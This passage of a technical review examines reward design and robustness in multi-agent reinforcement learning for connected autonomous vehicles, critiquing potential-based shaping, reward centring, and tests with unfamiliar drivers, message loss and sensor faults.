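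Suppose the reward per step is speed divided by 30 m/s, and γ is 0.996. A car that stays at 20 m/s forever has a value of 0.667/0.004, or about 167. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step of 0.1 s adds 0.1 m/s. If the car loses that extra speed after a second, it gains about 0.033, which is 0.02% of the value. If a network's estimates are off by 1%, in different directions for different actions, its errors are 50 times as large as the gain. With one decision per second, the same acceleration would add 1 m/s, and the gain would be 0.2% of the value.

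Tallec and colleagues found in experiments that deep Q-learning and DDPG, the single-agent algorithm behind MADDPG, collapsed when the time step was small. They did not test PPO, which they say may work in some settings. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to methods that learn the whole distribution of returns. It lists autonomous driving among the applications where the state changes continuously but the agent makes decisions at intervals.

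The difficulty therefore lies in the values as well as the reward, and changing the reward is only one way to address it.

### Remedies that keep the original task

Tallec and colleagues split the Q-function into Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt · A(s, a) and train separate networks to learn V and A. The rescaled advantage A does not shrink with the time step δt, so the network that ranks actions no longer has to learn tiny differences between large numbers. With matching changes to exploration and learning rates, their method performed similarly over a wide range of time steps.

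More recent theory supports the idea that frequent decisions need not make learning harder. In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) bound regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. An earlier bound they discuss contains the fourth power of the number of decisions, so going from one decision a second to ten would multiply that term by 10,000. Their bound does not grow with decision frequency, but it requires smoothness conditions and covers only a single controller, so it is weak evidence about roads with many vehicles.

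A simpler remedy is to decide less often. *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) tested this on simulated robot hands with a version of PPO that repeats each action. That version matched ordinary PPO on some tasks but did much worse on those that needed frequent feedback. In driving, a CAV can choose lanes once a second, as in the platooning method by Mu and colleagues, but braking decisions should be more frequent.

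Reward centring removes most of the large value that all actions share, which hides the differences between them. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average reward per step, r̄, from every reward, which lowers the value of every state by r̄/(1 − γ). In the example above, r̄ is 0.667, so the value falls from 167 to about zero, while the gain from accelerating stays at 0.033. In a queueing task with γ = 0.999, Q-learning learned values of around 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring increased the reward rate in simulated robot control by an average of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

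These gains come from tasks that never end, but Naik and colleagues warn that centring can change a task that does end. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average is −1, so every centred reward is zero and the agent has no reason to hurry. Whether this matters on a road depends on what counts as an episode, because traffic continues indefinitely but each vehicle's stay ends. Without discounting, as calculated earlier, the speed reward on a 250-metre road adds up to 83.3 at either 25 m/s or 10 m/s. If training treats each stay as an episode and the average reward is 0.6, centring changes the total to 23.3 at 25 m/s and −66.7 at 10 m/s. This changes the objective, in this case to favour faster driving.

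### The hybrid reward

Han and colleagues change the reward itself. They start from a potential function, which scores how well placed vehicle i is:

φ = exp(−(x_goal − x)² / 2σ²) / (ζ|y − y_target| + 1)

Here x is the position along the road, y is the lane, σ is 60 metres and ζ is 1. If the goal is at the end of the road, a car that arrives there in its target lane has a potential of 1, compared with 0.5 if it is one lane away and 0.25 if it is three lanes away. In the target lane, the potential is 0.61 60 metres before the end and 0.0002 at the entrance. The function therefore gives almost no guidance about lanes on the first half of the road, which Han and colleagues say encourages vehicles to explore.

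The reward combines the change in this potential with four other terms:

| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | dφ/dt, the change in potential per second | 9, averaged over CAVs |
| Acceleration bonus | 1 for accelerating, or for holding a speed of at least 28 m/s, otherwise 0 | 1, averaged over CAVs |
| Lane changes | −exp(−0.75t), where t is the time since the last change | 0.9, averaged over CAVs |
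| Traffic speed | mean speed of all vehicles divided by 30 m/s | 1 |
| Safety | exp(1/3 − 1/TTC) − 1 when TTC is under 3 seconds, and the full penalty of 1 for a collision | 2, summed over all vehicles |

The safety term penalises danger before a crash, with a value of −0.28 at a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds and −0.81 at 0.5 seconds. If t is in seconds, the lane-change term falls to about half its maximum after one second.

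Driving researchers already used progress rewards. The reward that Zhang and colleagues used for COIN consists mainly of the distance a vehicle gains along its lane in each step, plus a tenth of its normalised speed and a final reward, with weights taken from the MetaDrive simulator. The acceleration bonus is new. Han and colleagues added it because, as they acknowledge, a difference in potential stays weak when the state hardly changes.

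One step of acceleration at 3.5 m/s² adds 0.35 m/s. Even where the potential is steepest, 60 metres before the end, this extra speed raises the weighted progress term by only 0.03, while the bonus adds 1. Nearly all of the difference in reward between "accelerate" and "maintain speed" therefore comes from the bonus.

### Why potential-based shaping keeps the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form that is safe. For any potential function φ, one may add

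F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward R without changing which policies are best. They also showed that any other added reward can lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task.

The proof is short. The best Q-function of the original task satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Try Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − φ(s) as the Q-function of the shaped task. Its best value in the next state is max Q(s′, a′) − φ(s′), so the right-hand side becomes

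E[R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − γφ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − φ(s)

The φ(s′) terms cancel, leaving Q̂(s, a). So Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. It differs from Q by φ(s), which is the same for every action, so the same action has the highest value under both.

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action's value, so the gaps between actions stay as small as before. It can still help, as centring does, by removing a large common part of the values. It can also make the immediate reward reflect distant rewards. If φ were equal to the best value V, the immediate reward alone would rank the actions correctly.

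Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this guarantee concerns safety and does not establish that shaping speeds up learning. In theory, adding a constant to the potential does not change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep networks.

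Lu and colleagues (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that when players have their own rewards, potential-based shaping keeps the same set of Nash equilibria, even if each player has a different potential. Shaping may still change which of these equilibria the vehicles learn.

### What goes wrong at the exit

The proof assumes that the potential of the next state cancels out later. When a vehicle leaves, there is no later step. Adding up the shaping terms over a stay of T steps gives

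Σ_{k=0}^{T−1} γ^k (γφ(s_{k+1}) − φ(s_k)) = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)

because every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting potential does not depend on what the vehicle does. The exit potential does, and so does T. With an exit potential of 1 and γ = 0.996, a vehicle that leaves after 100 steps receives 0.67 and one that leaves after 250 steps receives 0.37. Leaving early pays, whatever the original reward was.

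*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping reverses an agent's choice. The agent can end the episode at one of two exits. The first has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no real reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no real reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

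His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when a simulation stops after a fixed number of steps. The last shaping term then subtracts the shaping reward the vehicle has collected. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

On an open road, a designer can get this effect without a special rule by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the team's reward, where Φ(s) is the sum of the potentials of all CAVs in the zone. When a car with a potential of 1 leaves, Φ falls by 1, and the added term deducts that 1 from the team's reward. The original proof applies as long as the traffic continues and the number of vehicles has a limit. *Hybrid Differential Reward* instead adds up the progress of the vehicles that are present and subtracts nothing when one leaves.

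But the potential is the only part of the hybrid reward that depends on a vehicle's target lane. With this correction, the shaping terms would cancel out, and a vehicle would gain from reaching that lane only where being in the wrong one slowed traffic or caused danger. The progress term therefore has to change the best policy to get vehicles into their target lanes. A cleaner design would give a separate reward for leaving in the target lane and use the potential only to guide vehicles towards it.

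In tree search, the potential at the last step can stand in for rewards beyond the horizon, because a search that looks three seconds ahead stops long before most vehicles leave. Setting that potential to zero would discard this information. Grześ cites a proof that such planning approaches the best policy as the horizon grows, but with a short horizon the chosen action depends on how good the potential is.

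### From the theorem to the reward in use

Han and colleagues prove the standard theorem and then build a reward that departs from it in several ways.

The progress term is a time derivative, roughly (φ(s′) − φ(s))/δt. Dividing by δt only multiplies the potential by ten, which is harmless. Leaving out γ is not. Under the theorem's formula, a car standing still at a potential of 1 loses 0.004 per step, and these small losses are part of what makes the sum cancel. Under the derivative it loses nothing. The discounted sum becomes

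γ^{T−1} φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ_{k=1}^{T−1} γ^{k−1} φ(s_k)

so a vehicle also collects a little for every step it spends at a high potential. For cars that cross the road at a constant speed in their target lane, the total is about 0.76 at 25 m/s (100 steps) and 0.50 at 10 m/s (250 steps). After multiplying by the weight of 9 and dividing by 0.1 seconds, the advantage of the faster car is about 23 points if it is the only CAV. The safety penalty for one vehicle is at most 2 points per step.

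When progress is averaged over the CAVs, a rise in potential and a later fall of the same size again fail to cancel if a vehicle has entered or left in between. If one CAV raises its potential by 0.1, the team's average progress is 0.1 when that CAV is alone and 0.025 when three others are present.

The combined objective in the paper's theory has a more basic problem. It is

J = (1 − α) J_progress + α J_action

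where J_progress adds up the shaping terms alone, J_action is the expected immediate reward, and α sets the balance. The theorem covers shaping terms that a designer adds to the task reward, not terms that replace it, a distinction that Bahrpeyma also draws. Over an endless task, J_progress equals −φ(s_0) for every policy, so there is nothing in it to maximise. All the guidance would have to come from J_action, and the gradient that Han and colleagues give for that part uses the immediate reward where the usual formula uses Q. It therefore ignores what an action does to later traffic. The reward they actually used is better than this objective, since it includes speed, safety and lane changes, but their proof of invariance does not cover it.

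The convergence proof does not cover the acceleration bonus either. It assumes that the reward varies smoothly with the action, but the bonus jumps from 0 to 1. The proof also shows only that learning will reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor policy.

The published formula for the sideways part of the gradient has the wrong sign. Differentiating the potential gives

∂φ/∂y = −φ ζ sign(y − y_target) / (ζ|y − y_target| + 1)

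but both versions of the work leave out the minus. Take a car in lane 3 whose target is lane 0. Moving right should earn 0.25φ, and the printed formula charges that amount instead. The paper's own map of the rewards shows high values for moving towards the target lane, so this is probably a misprint or a reversed direction convention in the code. Anyone who copies the formula should check it, because with lanes numbered in the direction of y it would train cars to avoid their exits.

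Even with the right sign, the derivative is a poor measure of a whole lane change. At the end of the road, moving from one lane away into the target lane raises the potential φ by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, but the derivative at the starting lane gives only 0.25. Computing φ before and after the step would avoid both this error and the sign problem.

### A bonus for pressing the accelerator

The acceleration bonus depends on the action and is not a difference in potential, so no theorem guarantees that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A car that holds a steady 20 m/s gets no bonus. If it instead alternates between accelerating and braking equally hard, it gets a bonus of 1 every other step without arriving any sooner, and the reward does not penalise the jerky ride.

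The bonus can also outweigh the safety penalty. With one CAV in the zone, a single vehicle's safety penalty exceeds the bonus only when the time-to-collision is below about one second. With four CAVs, averaging reduces the bonus to 0.25 per vehicle, and the threshold rises to about 2.1 seconds. A CAV may still brake earlier to avoid penalties at later steps.

One fix is to correct the bonus during training. As Bahrpeyma explains, the method in Forbes and colleagues' *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) estimates the task's value and the bonus's value separately. If an action is worse for the task, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. This allows bonuses that depend on actions, and it improved exploration in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. But the correction depends on identifying which action is worse for the task, which becomes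 difficult at ten decisions a second. Forbes and colleagues also describe an older method that gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, which would be easy to try for driving. The bonus could help cars learn to move, and the final policy would be optimized only for the other reward terms.

### What the experiments found

The earlier version is the better source of numbers. Han and colleagues simulated a 250-metre road with four lanes in one direction, 250 vehicles per hour in each lane and a speed limit of 25 m/s. They trained QMIX with three rewards. The general reward averages speed, vehicles with satisfied intentions, collisions and frequent lane changes over all vehicles. The centred reward subtracts the mean from it, and the differentiated reward is an early form of the hybrid one. The table gives average speed in m/s and the percentage of CAVs that reached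 their target:

| CAV share | General: speed, success | Centred: speed, success | Differentiated: speed, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.0, 49% | 11.0, 61% | 11.5, 96% |
| 50% | 1.8, 36% | 14.2, 69% | 12.1, 97% |
| 70% | 0.2, 40% | 0.6, 70% | 12.0, 95% |
| 100% | 0.8, 30% | 12.6, 63% | 16.8, 89% |

The differentiated reward had the highest success rate at every CAV share. It also kept vehicles further apart, with an average minimum gap of 32 to 54 metres, compared with 1 to 22 metres for the other two.

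"Success" here probably means being in a suitable lane, not reaching the end of the road. A car that averages 0.2 m/s moves less than four metres in an 18-second episode. If cars start in random lanes and never change, a third will be in a suitable one. The general reward's success rates of 30% to 40% at the three higher shares are therefore close to what stationary cars would achieve.

The general reward largely failed to produce moving traffic, so improving on it is a modest achievement. As the CAV share rises, the centred reward's average speed falls from 14.2 to 0.6 m/s and then recovers to 12.6 m/s, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of traffic. The general reward also divides the number of collisions by the number of vehicles, while the differentiated reward counts every collision in full. This difference, separate from the use of differences in the reward, could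 explain part of the larger gaps.

For *Hybrid Differential Reward*, Han and colleagues kept the 250-metre, four-lane road and raised the top speed to 30 m/s. They also raised γ from 0.98 to 0.996, so a reward takes 25 seconds instead of five to fall to about 37% of its value. They trained QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG with each of four designs: a general reward based on speed and safety, the hybrid reward, and a centred version of each.

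They report these results almost entirely as curves, with no table of final values and no number of training runs:

- **QMIX:** The hybrid reward led to the fastest learning and levelled off after about 600,000 training steps. It had the highest speed and success rate, and was the only reward with which collisions fell quickly to nearly zero.
- **MAPPO:** Only the hybrid reward produced a useful policy. With the other three, average speed stayed extremely low.
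- **MADDPG:** Training was unstable with every reward, and success rates fluctuated severely. The hybrid reward still had the best final score. The centred hybrid reward had the most collisions, at 0.145 per hour.

In the separate tree-search test, which used a fixed number of vehicles, the hybrid reward again gave the best results at every search budget. Its results had nearly stopped improving at the largest budget while the others were still improving, so more search might shrink its advantage.

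Centring made the hybrid reward perform worse in all these tests. Han and colleagues suggest that subtracting a baseline disrupts the signals that distinguish actions. But in a task that never ends, subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the differences between actions unchanged. A more likely cause is that some episodes or simulated plans end early. Centring makes the reward for every below-average step negative, so crashing early can again give a higher total reward than driving on. This would fit the higher number of collisions, but Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

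### What the comparison says about rewards and algorithms

The same reward performed best with three learning algorithms and a search method, so its advantage is unlikely to depend on any one algorithm. On this road, whether MAPPO learned to drive at all could depend on the reward.

The experiments do not identify which part of the reward helped. Han and colleagues did not test the potential and the bonus separately, or the general reward with the new safety penalty. Adding a plain reward for reaching the target lane might have closed much of the gap. They also kept the decision interval at a tenth of a second, which leaves their explanation untested. If vanishing differences caused the general reward to fail, it should do better at one or two decisions a second, and the hybrid reward's lead should shrink. If the lead stayed the same, something else would be the cause, such as the weights.

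The results are even less useful for ranking the algorithms. All three learning methods ran with the same general settings, but settings that suit QMIX may be poor for MAPPO. MADDPG's instability could come from the algorithm, its treatment of discrete actions or a bad learning rate. Tree search solved a different task, in which it could use a simulator at every decision.

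## Do the learned policies hold up outside their training conditions?

A policy can come to depend on anything that stays the same throughout its training, such as polite drivers, messages that arrive on time or accurate sensors. Most of the experiments described so far used the same simulator settings to generate the training and test traffic. A harder test is to change the conditions without retraining the policy.

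### Unfamiliar human drivers

*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind. Four CAVs drove among 18 simulated human drivers on a highway where one human-driven car had to merge or exit. All the human drivers followed the same two rules, one for speed and one for lane changes, but with different parameters. Conservative drivers kept a 3-second gap and accelerated at up to 1 m/s², while aggressive drivers kept a 0.5-second gap and accelerated at up to 7 m/s².

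Valiente and colleagues trained CAVs in eight settings (merging or exiting, among conservative, moderate, aggressive or mixed drivers) and tested each policy in all eight. CAVs trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones. Conservative drivers open gaps without help, so the CAVs probably learned to rely on them to do so. Training among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best.

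The "new" drivers in this test differ from those seen in training only in a few parameters, some of which are unrealistic. For example, the aggressive drivers' normal braking is 12 m/s², harder than most cars can brake in an emergency.

Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, also tested sudden changes in behaviour. Their method controls CAVs at a four-way intersection without traffic lights. When a CAV is at the front of its lane and within 55 metres of the stop line, it chooses between Stop and Go ten times a second, in four steps:

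1. It builds a graph of up to three vehicles per lane from the data it has received.
2. A network with a memory estimates what each human driver intends from that driver's recent movements.
3. The learned policy chooses Stop or Go, and the CAV sends this intention to the others.
4. A set of rules, called arbitration, changes Go to Stop if a CAV with higher priority or a human driver is likely to be in the way.

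Fan and colleagues then tested one fixed policy in ten kinds of traffic. The share of vehicles involved in a collision was 0.36% when most human drivers were aggressive, 0.18% when most were hesitant, and 0.10% in heavy traffic alone. It rose to 8.42% in a final test that combined heavy traffic, 70% aggressive drivers and abrupt manoeuvres. Every 12 to 22 seconds in this test, one human-driven vehicle braked hard, forced a lane change or did something similar. Heavy traffic and aggressive drivers had caused few collisions separately, so the abrupt manoeuvres probably caused the increase, though the test does not isolate them.

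The collisions did not show up in the other measures. Vehicles took 43.1 seconds to cross on average, compared with 44.7 in heavy traffic alone, and all of them left the intersection. Vehicles that collided must therefore have kept driving and been counted as successful crossings.

Another approach is to plan for wrong predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that gives a probability for each possible action of a nearby human driver. The method calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and gives closer vehicles more weight. This weighted entropy sets how much probability the method may shift towards bad outcomes when it estimates future return.

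Suppose a situation is worth 10 if a driver stays in lane and 0 if the driver cuts in, and the network predicts a 90% chance of staying. The average is then 9. The entropy of this prediction is 0.325, so the method may lower the chance of staying to 57.5%, which reduces the average to 5.75.

Entropy measures how unsure the network is, so it can be low even when the network is often wrong. If an unfamiliar driver resembles a polite one, the network may assign a 99% probability that the driver will stay in lane. The value then falls only to 9.3, even if such drivers actually cut in 50% of the time.

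### Late and lost messages

In SIGN-MAPPO, a CAV keeps the last valid record of every other vehicle until a newer one arrives, so two CAVs can have different recorded positions for the same car. Fan and colleagues delayed these records by 30 to 180 milliseconds and, in separate tests, dropped 10% to 50% of them. They compared each episode with one that had the same traffic and perfect communication. Completion and collision rates hardly changed, but crossing times rose by one to two times their normal standard deviation across episodes.

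These delays are short compared with the movements of the cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds.

Losing half the messages is less severe than it sounds, because the vehicles send new ones ten times a second. If each message has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance of receiving nothing for half a second is 1 in 32. A lorry that blocked the signal for three seconds would be a harder test, because a car at 50 km/h covers 42 of the last 55 metres in that time.

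In another experiment, Fan and colleagues removed the exchange of intentions completely. The share of vehicles that got through fell from 97.5% to 90.8%, and the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%, which suggests that a long outage could have a similar effect. Losing up to half of the intention messages had little effect.

Expressing changes as multiples of the standard deviation can also hide a rise in rare events. Suppose every episode has 90 vehicles, and two of 45 episodes each contain one two-car crash. The average collision rate is 0.10%, with a standard deviation of about 0.46% between episodes. An increase of a third of a standard deviation would look small on a chart but raise the rate to 0.25%.

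### False observations

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, studied four CAVs at a merge where a vehicle may misjudge a neighbour's position and speed. Alongside a MADDPG policy, they trained an adversary, a network that chooses the size of the error, within a limit, to reduce the vehicles' total reward. The vehicle that makes the error and the neighbour it misjudges are chosen at random.

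Each CAV has a memory network that compares new observations with earlier ones. It estimates the probability that an observation is false and suggests a corrected value. The table gives averages over six training runs:

| Method | Faults | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | none | 11.3% |
| MADDPG | adversarial | 22.9% |
| New method without the memory network | adversarial | 15.1% |
| New method | adversarial | 12.5% |

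The faults doubled MADDPG's collision rate, and the new method removed about 90% of the increase. The version without a memory network already cut the rate to 15.1%, so much of the improvement came from changes to training, such as letting the critics see the true observations. A rate of 12.5% is still far too high for a road, but Shi and colleagues made the task difficult on purpose, with random starting speeds and strict minimum gaps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how faults affect collisions than of how safe the vehicles would be on a road.

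Shi and colleagues tested the best of the six trained policies with other faults and found that random errors caused more collisions than the adversary it was trained against. The collision rate was 10.4% with random errors and 6.8% with the adversary. The adversary is meant to lower the reward, which it can also do by making vehicles brake unnecessarily. Training against the errors that reduce the reward most may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

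The memory network detected 95.8% of the faults and raised few false alarms. It reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres, which is still most of a car's length. Slow drift was harder to detect. In one example, the error grew by a metre per step, and the network detected it only at four metres. The network also learned from observations labelled true or false. A simulator can supply these labels, but on a road they would require a second, more reliable measurement.

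### TPE-MARL: rewarding unfamiliar situations

Training can also prepare vehicles by leading them into a wider range of situations. In *Topology Enhanced MARL*, Han and colleagues reward CAVs for reaching traffic situations they have rarely seen. Exact positions and speeds almost never repeat, so the method needs a way to decide when two situations count as the same. TPE-MARL groups them as follows:

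1. It describes each CAV with a list of numbers covering its position, speed, intention and surroundings.
2. It subtracts one CAV's list from another's. The difference, treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, has a length and a direction.
3. It converts the direction into nine binary digits. Each digit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the arrow points to, which gives 512 possible codes.
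4. It rounds the length to one of 20 levels.
5. It collects the codes and lengths for all the CAVs. Situations with the same collection belong to the same group.

The third step uses SimHash, which usually gives similar directions similar codes. If two arrows are 10° apart, each digit of their codes matches with probability 1 − 10/180, or 94%, and all nine digits match about 60% of the time. If they are 90° apart, all nine match only 0.2% of the time.

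The learning algorithm is QMIX with the hybrid reward from the previous section and two others. The novelty reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the current group, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth.

The collaboration reward comes from a network that predicts a CAV's next situation from summaries of how the surrounding vehicles have been driving. The algorithm replaces one neighbour's summary with random numbers and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. A larger drop in accuracy means the neighbour's behaviour was more informative, and the CAVs earn more for it. The CAVs need neither reward after training.

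With the collaboration reward at ten times its best weight, the CAVs almost stopped moving, probably because a stationary scene is easy to predict. Their success rate still stayed high, so success here, as in the previous section, probably did not mean reaching the end of the road.

Han and colleagues tested the grouping on 28,743 pairs of interacting vehicles. They used tree search to find the best actions in each situation, then compared situations within the same group. In over 92% of cases, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1, was below 0.3. Situations can differ a lot and still meet this threshold. If the only options are braking and holding speed, and the probability of braking is 90% in one situation and 30% in another, the divergence is just below 0.3. Han and colleagues give no figure for situations in different groups, so it is unclear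 how much the grouping helps.

They trained TPE-MARL on a three-lane road with three traffic levels (400, 600 and 700 vehicles per hour per lane) and four CAV shares from 25% to 100%. Each of the 12 settings had five random seeds. The table gives averages for TPE-MARL, a version of QMIX without the extra rewards, and three other exploration methods:

| Method | Speed (m/s) | Success | Collisions (per thousand) |
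|---|---|---|---|
| TPE-MARL | 17.4 | 98.4% | 1.18 |
| QMIX without extra rewards | 16.9 | 84.4% | 1.66 |
| SI2E | 16.3 | 94.6% | 1.33 |
| MASER | 16.9 | 80.1% | 0.54 |
| CDS, which rewards varied behaviour | 5.5 | 91.5% | 17.86 |

The extra rewards raised success by 14 percentage points, but MASER had fewer than half as many collisions. The unit for collisions is unclear, because the tables use "per thousand" while the text gives the same numbers as percentages. These results show that the method learns well at several traffic levels, but not that a policy trained at one level works at another, because each setting had its own training runs.

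### What "optimal" means when the yardstick is a search

Han and colleagues also compared TPE-MARL with the parallel-update tree search from their earlier work. The search sees the full state, while each CAV sees only its own observations. They call the search exact and treat it as a theoretical upper limit. In each pair of numbers below, the search comes first:

| CAV share | Speed (m/s) | Success | Collisions (per thousand) |
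|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.2, 16.7 | 99.8%, 99.3% | 0.18, 1.03 |
| 50% | 17.0, 17.1 | 99.8%, 98.9% | 0.29, 1.11 |
| 100% | 18.1, 18.8 | 99.6%, 97.8% | 0.14, 0.30 |

TPE-MARL came within two percentage points of the search's success rate and drove slightly faster, but it had two to six times as many collisions. Han and colleagues attribute the speed difference to the search's finite planning horizon, which contradicts their description of the search as exact. The speeds alone do not disprove that the search is optimal, because a policy can drive faster than the optimal one if it gives up safety.

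"Optimal" could mean that no policy earns a higher return in the whole game. A tree search can establish this only if it looks far enough ahead, tries enough possibilities, and uses the true probabilities of human drivers' actions. Otherwise, its choice is only the best it found. If that choice falls 5 points short of the true optimum, a policy 0.2 points below the search could be 5.2 points short.

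Han and colleagues measured how often the learned actions matched the search's choices during one episode. The action for a single CAV matched in 69% of steps, and the whole joint action matched in 16%. When the joint actions differed, the gap in estimated value averaged 0.23, which they call negligible. But values are always close together at ten decisions a second, as the previous section explained. Comparing this gap with the gap for randomly chosen actions would show whether 0.23 is small.

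They also report average optimality scores of 0.97 for lane choices and 0.99 for speed choices over 1,000 scenes, but give no formula for the score. Two further tests would be more informative. Running the search with a longer horizon and more simulations would show whether its results still improve. Comparing the total reward that the search and the policy earn in the same traffic would show whether the search is an upper limit.

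### Model cars in a laboratory

Han and colleagues then ran the policy on robots about a tenth of a car's size, each 45 centimetres long and 22 centimetres wide, in lanes 36 centimetres across. The robots have a top speed of 1 m/s and locate themselves with lasers and motion sensors 30 times a second. The task was a zipper merge, in which one CAV slows down so that another can move in ahead of it. Han and colleagues mention two CAVs and one HDV, but do not give the total number of robots or say who or what controlled the HDV.

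They ran ten trials and compared the policy with a reactive rule and with vehicles that had learned independently:

| Method | Time to complete the task (s) | Tracking error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive rule | 11.24 ± 0.45 | 3.1 |
| Independent learning | 10.51 ± 0.72 | 4.3 |
| TPE-MARL | 9.16 ± 0.15 | 3.2 |

TPE-MARL was 13% faster than independent learning and more consistent. The full cycle from sensing to movement took 45 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond decision interval. The policy therefore worked despite real delays and imprecise steering.

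The policy needed no retraining for the robots, but its input had to be corrected because lane changes are instantaneous in the simulator, whereas a robot occupies parts of two lanes while it crosses. Han and colleagues added a virtual vehicle to the second lane during the manoeuvre so that other vehicles would not treat the space as free.

The robots' small scale also makes crashes easier to avoid. A robot braking at 5 m/s² from 1 m/s stops in 10 centimetres, less than a quarter of its length, while a car braking equally hard from 10 m/s needs 10 metres, more than two car lengths. The robots can therefore recover from late decisions that would cause a crash at full size.

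### Tests on public roads

In 2022, researchers tested traffic-smoothing controllers in about 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. These controllers are designed to even out the waves of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic. The test resembles an open Markov game in some ways, since many controlled vehicles shared the road with human drivers and the vehicles near any given point kept changing.

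A cruise controller makes much simpler decisions, though, because it chooses only the vehicle's speed while the driver still steers and changes lanes. One car can help smooth traffic by driving steadily, but a tight merge requires two vehicles to choose matching actions at the same moment. A successful smoothing test is therefore evidence that automated speed control can work in open traffic, but it provides little evidence about joint lane changes.

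Han and colleagues report that engineers often had to modify such controllers after training, or fall back on fixed rules that override the learned policy, when the simulation had not included the ways other drivers cut in. They cite *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training and deploying these controllers. Han and colleagues argue that overriding the policy loses some of the benefit of cooperation.

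### Why the results are hard to compare

The four main studies in this section differ in their traffic, their use of random seeds and their collision measures:

| Study | Vehicles | Human drivers | Random seeds | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiente and colleagues | 4 CAVs, 18 HDVs | two rules, three styles | several training runs | share of episodes |
| Fan and colleagues | 90 in the main test, half CAVs | three styles, plus abrupt manoeuvres | three, for test traffic | share of vehicles |
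| Shi and colleagues | 4 CAVs | none | six training runs | not defined |
| Han and colleagues | open traffic, 25% to 100% CAVs | rules with random errors | five per setting | not defined |

The same crashes can look common or rare depending on how collisions are measured. Two crashes, each involving two cars, in 45 episodes with 90 vehicles each affect 0.10% of vehicles but 4.4% of episodes. If every episode lasts 6,000 steps, a crash begins in less than 0.001% of steps. A study that reports any one of these figures should also give the number of crashes and the distance driven.

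Training the same algorithm with different seeds can produce very different policies. The best of Shi and colleagues' six training runs had about half the average collision rate under adversarial faults. Fan and colleagues used three seeds to vary the test traffic for a fixed policy, so their results do not measure this difference between training runs.

Few studies change the arrival rate without retraining, although it strongly affects how many vehicles are in the game. When Fan and colleagues did so, the average crossing time rose from 15.2 seconds in light traffic to 44.7 seconds in heavy traffic, the largest effect of any single change they tested. They varied only the overall level of demand. A surge halfway through an episode would also test whether a policy can cope with a sudden rise in the number of vehicles.

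### Why study crashes in simulation?

Researchers can reply that simulation is the only safe place to study crashes, since a policy should not learn to merge by hitting real cars. A simulator can also repeat the same near-collision with two different policies, which no road test can do exactly.

Road tests are also slow at measuring rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a system crashes no more than once per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without a crash. The fleet would have to start again from zero after every major change to the policy.

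This is a good argument for training and early testing in simulation, but it does not make a simulated crash rate valid for real roads, because that rate depends on how the simulated people drive. More realistic tests can reduce the gap between simulation and real roads without putting anyone in danger. For example, people in driving simulators could respond to the CAVs, or the policy could run on real vehicle computers and radios while software simulates the traffic. Fan and colleagues plan tests with real hardware and recorded message delays.

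### What safety filters do and do not guarantee

Safety filters, such as the safety modules added to MAPPO and MADDPG, replace actions that look dangerous. Valiente and colleagues' filter predicts the time-to-collision over several steps. If the predicted time falls below a threshold, the CAV takes the safe action that the policy rates highest. If no action passes the check, the filter picks the one with the best safety score, though that action may still end in a crash.

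Time-to-collision can also miss a danger completely. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart. The gap is not closing, so the time-to-collision is infinite. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The rear car, braking at 3.5 m/s², needs 57 metres to stop, so it hits the front car.

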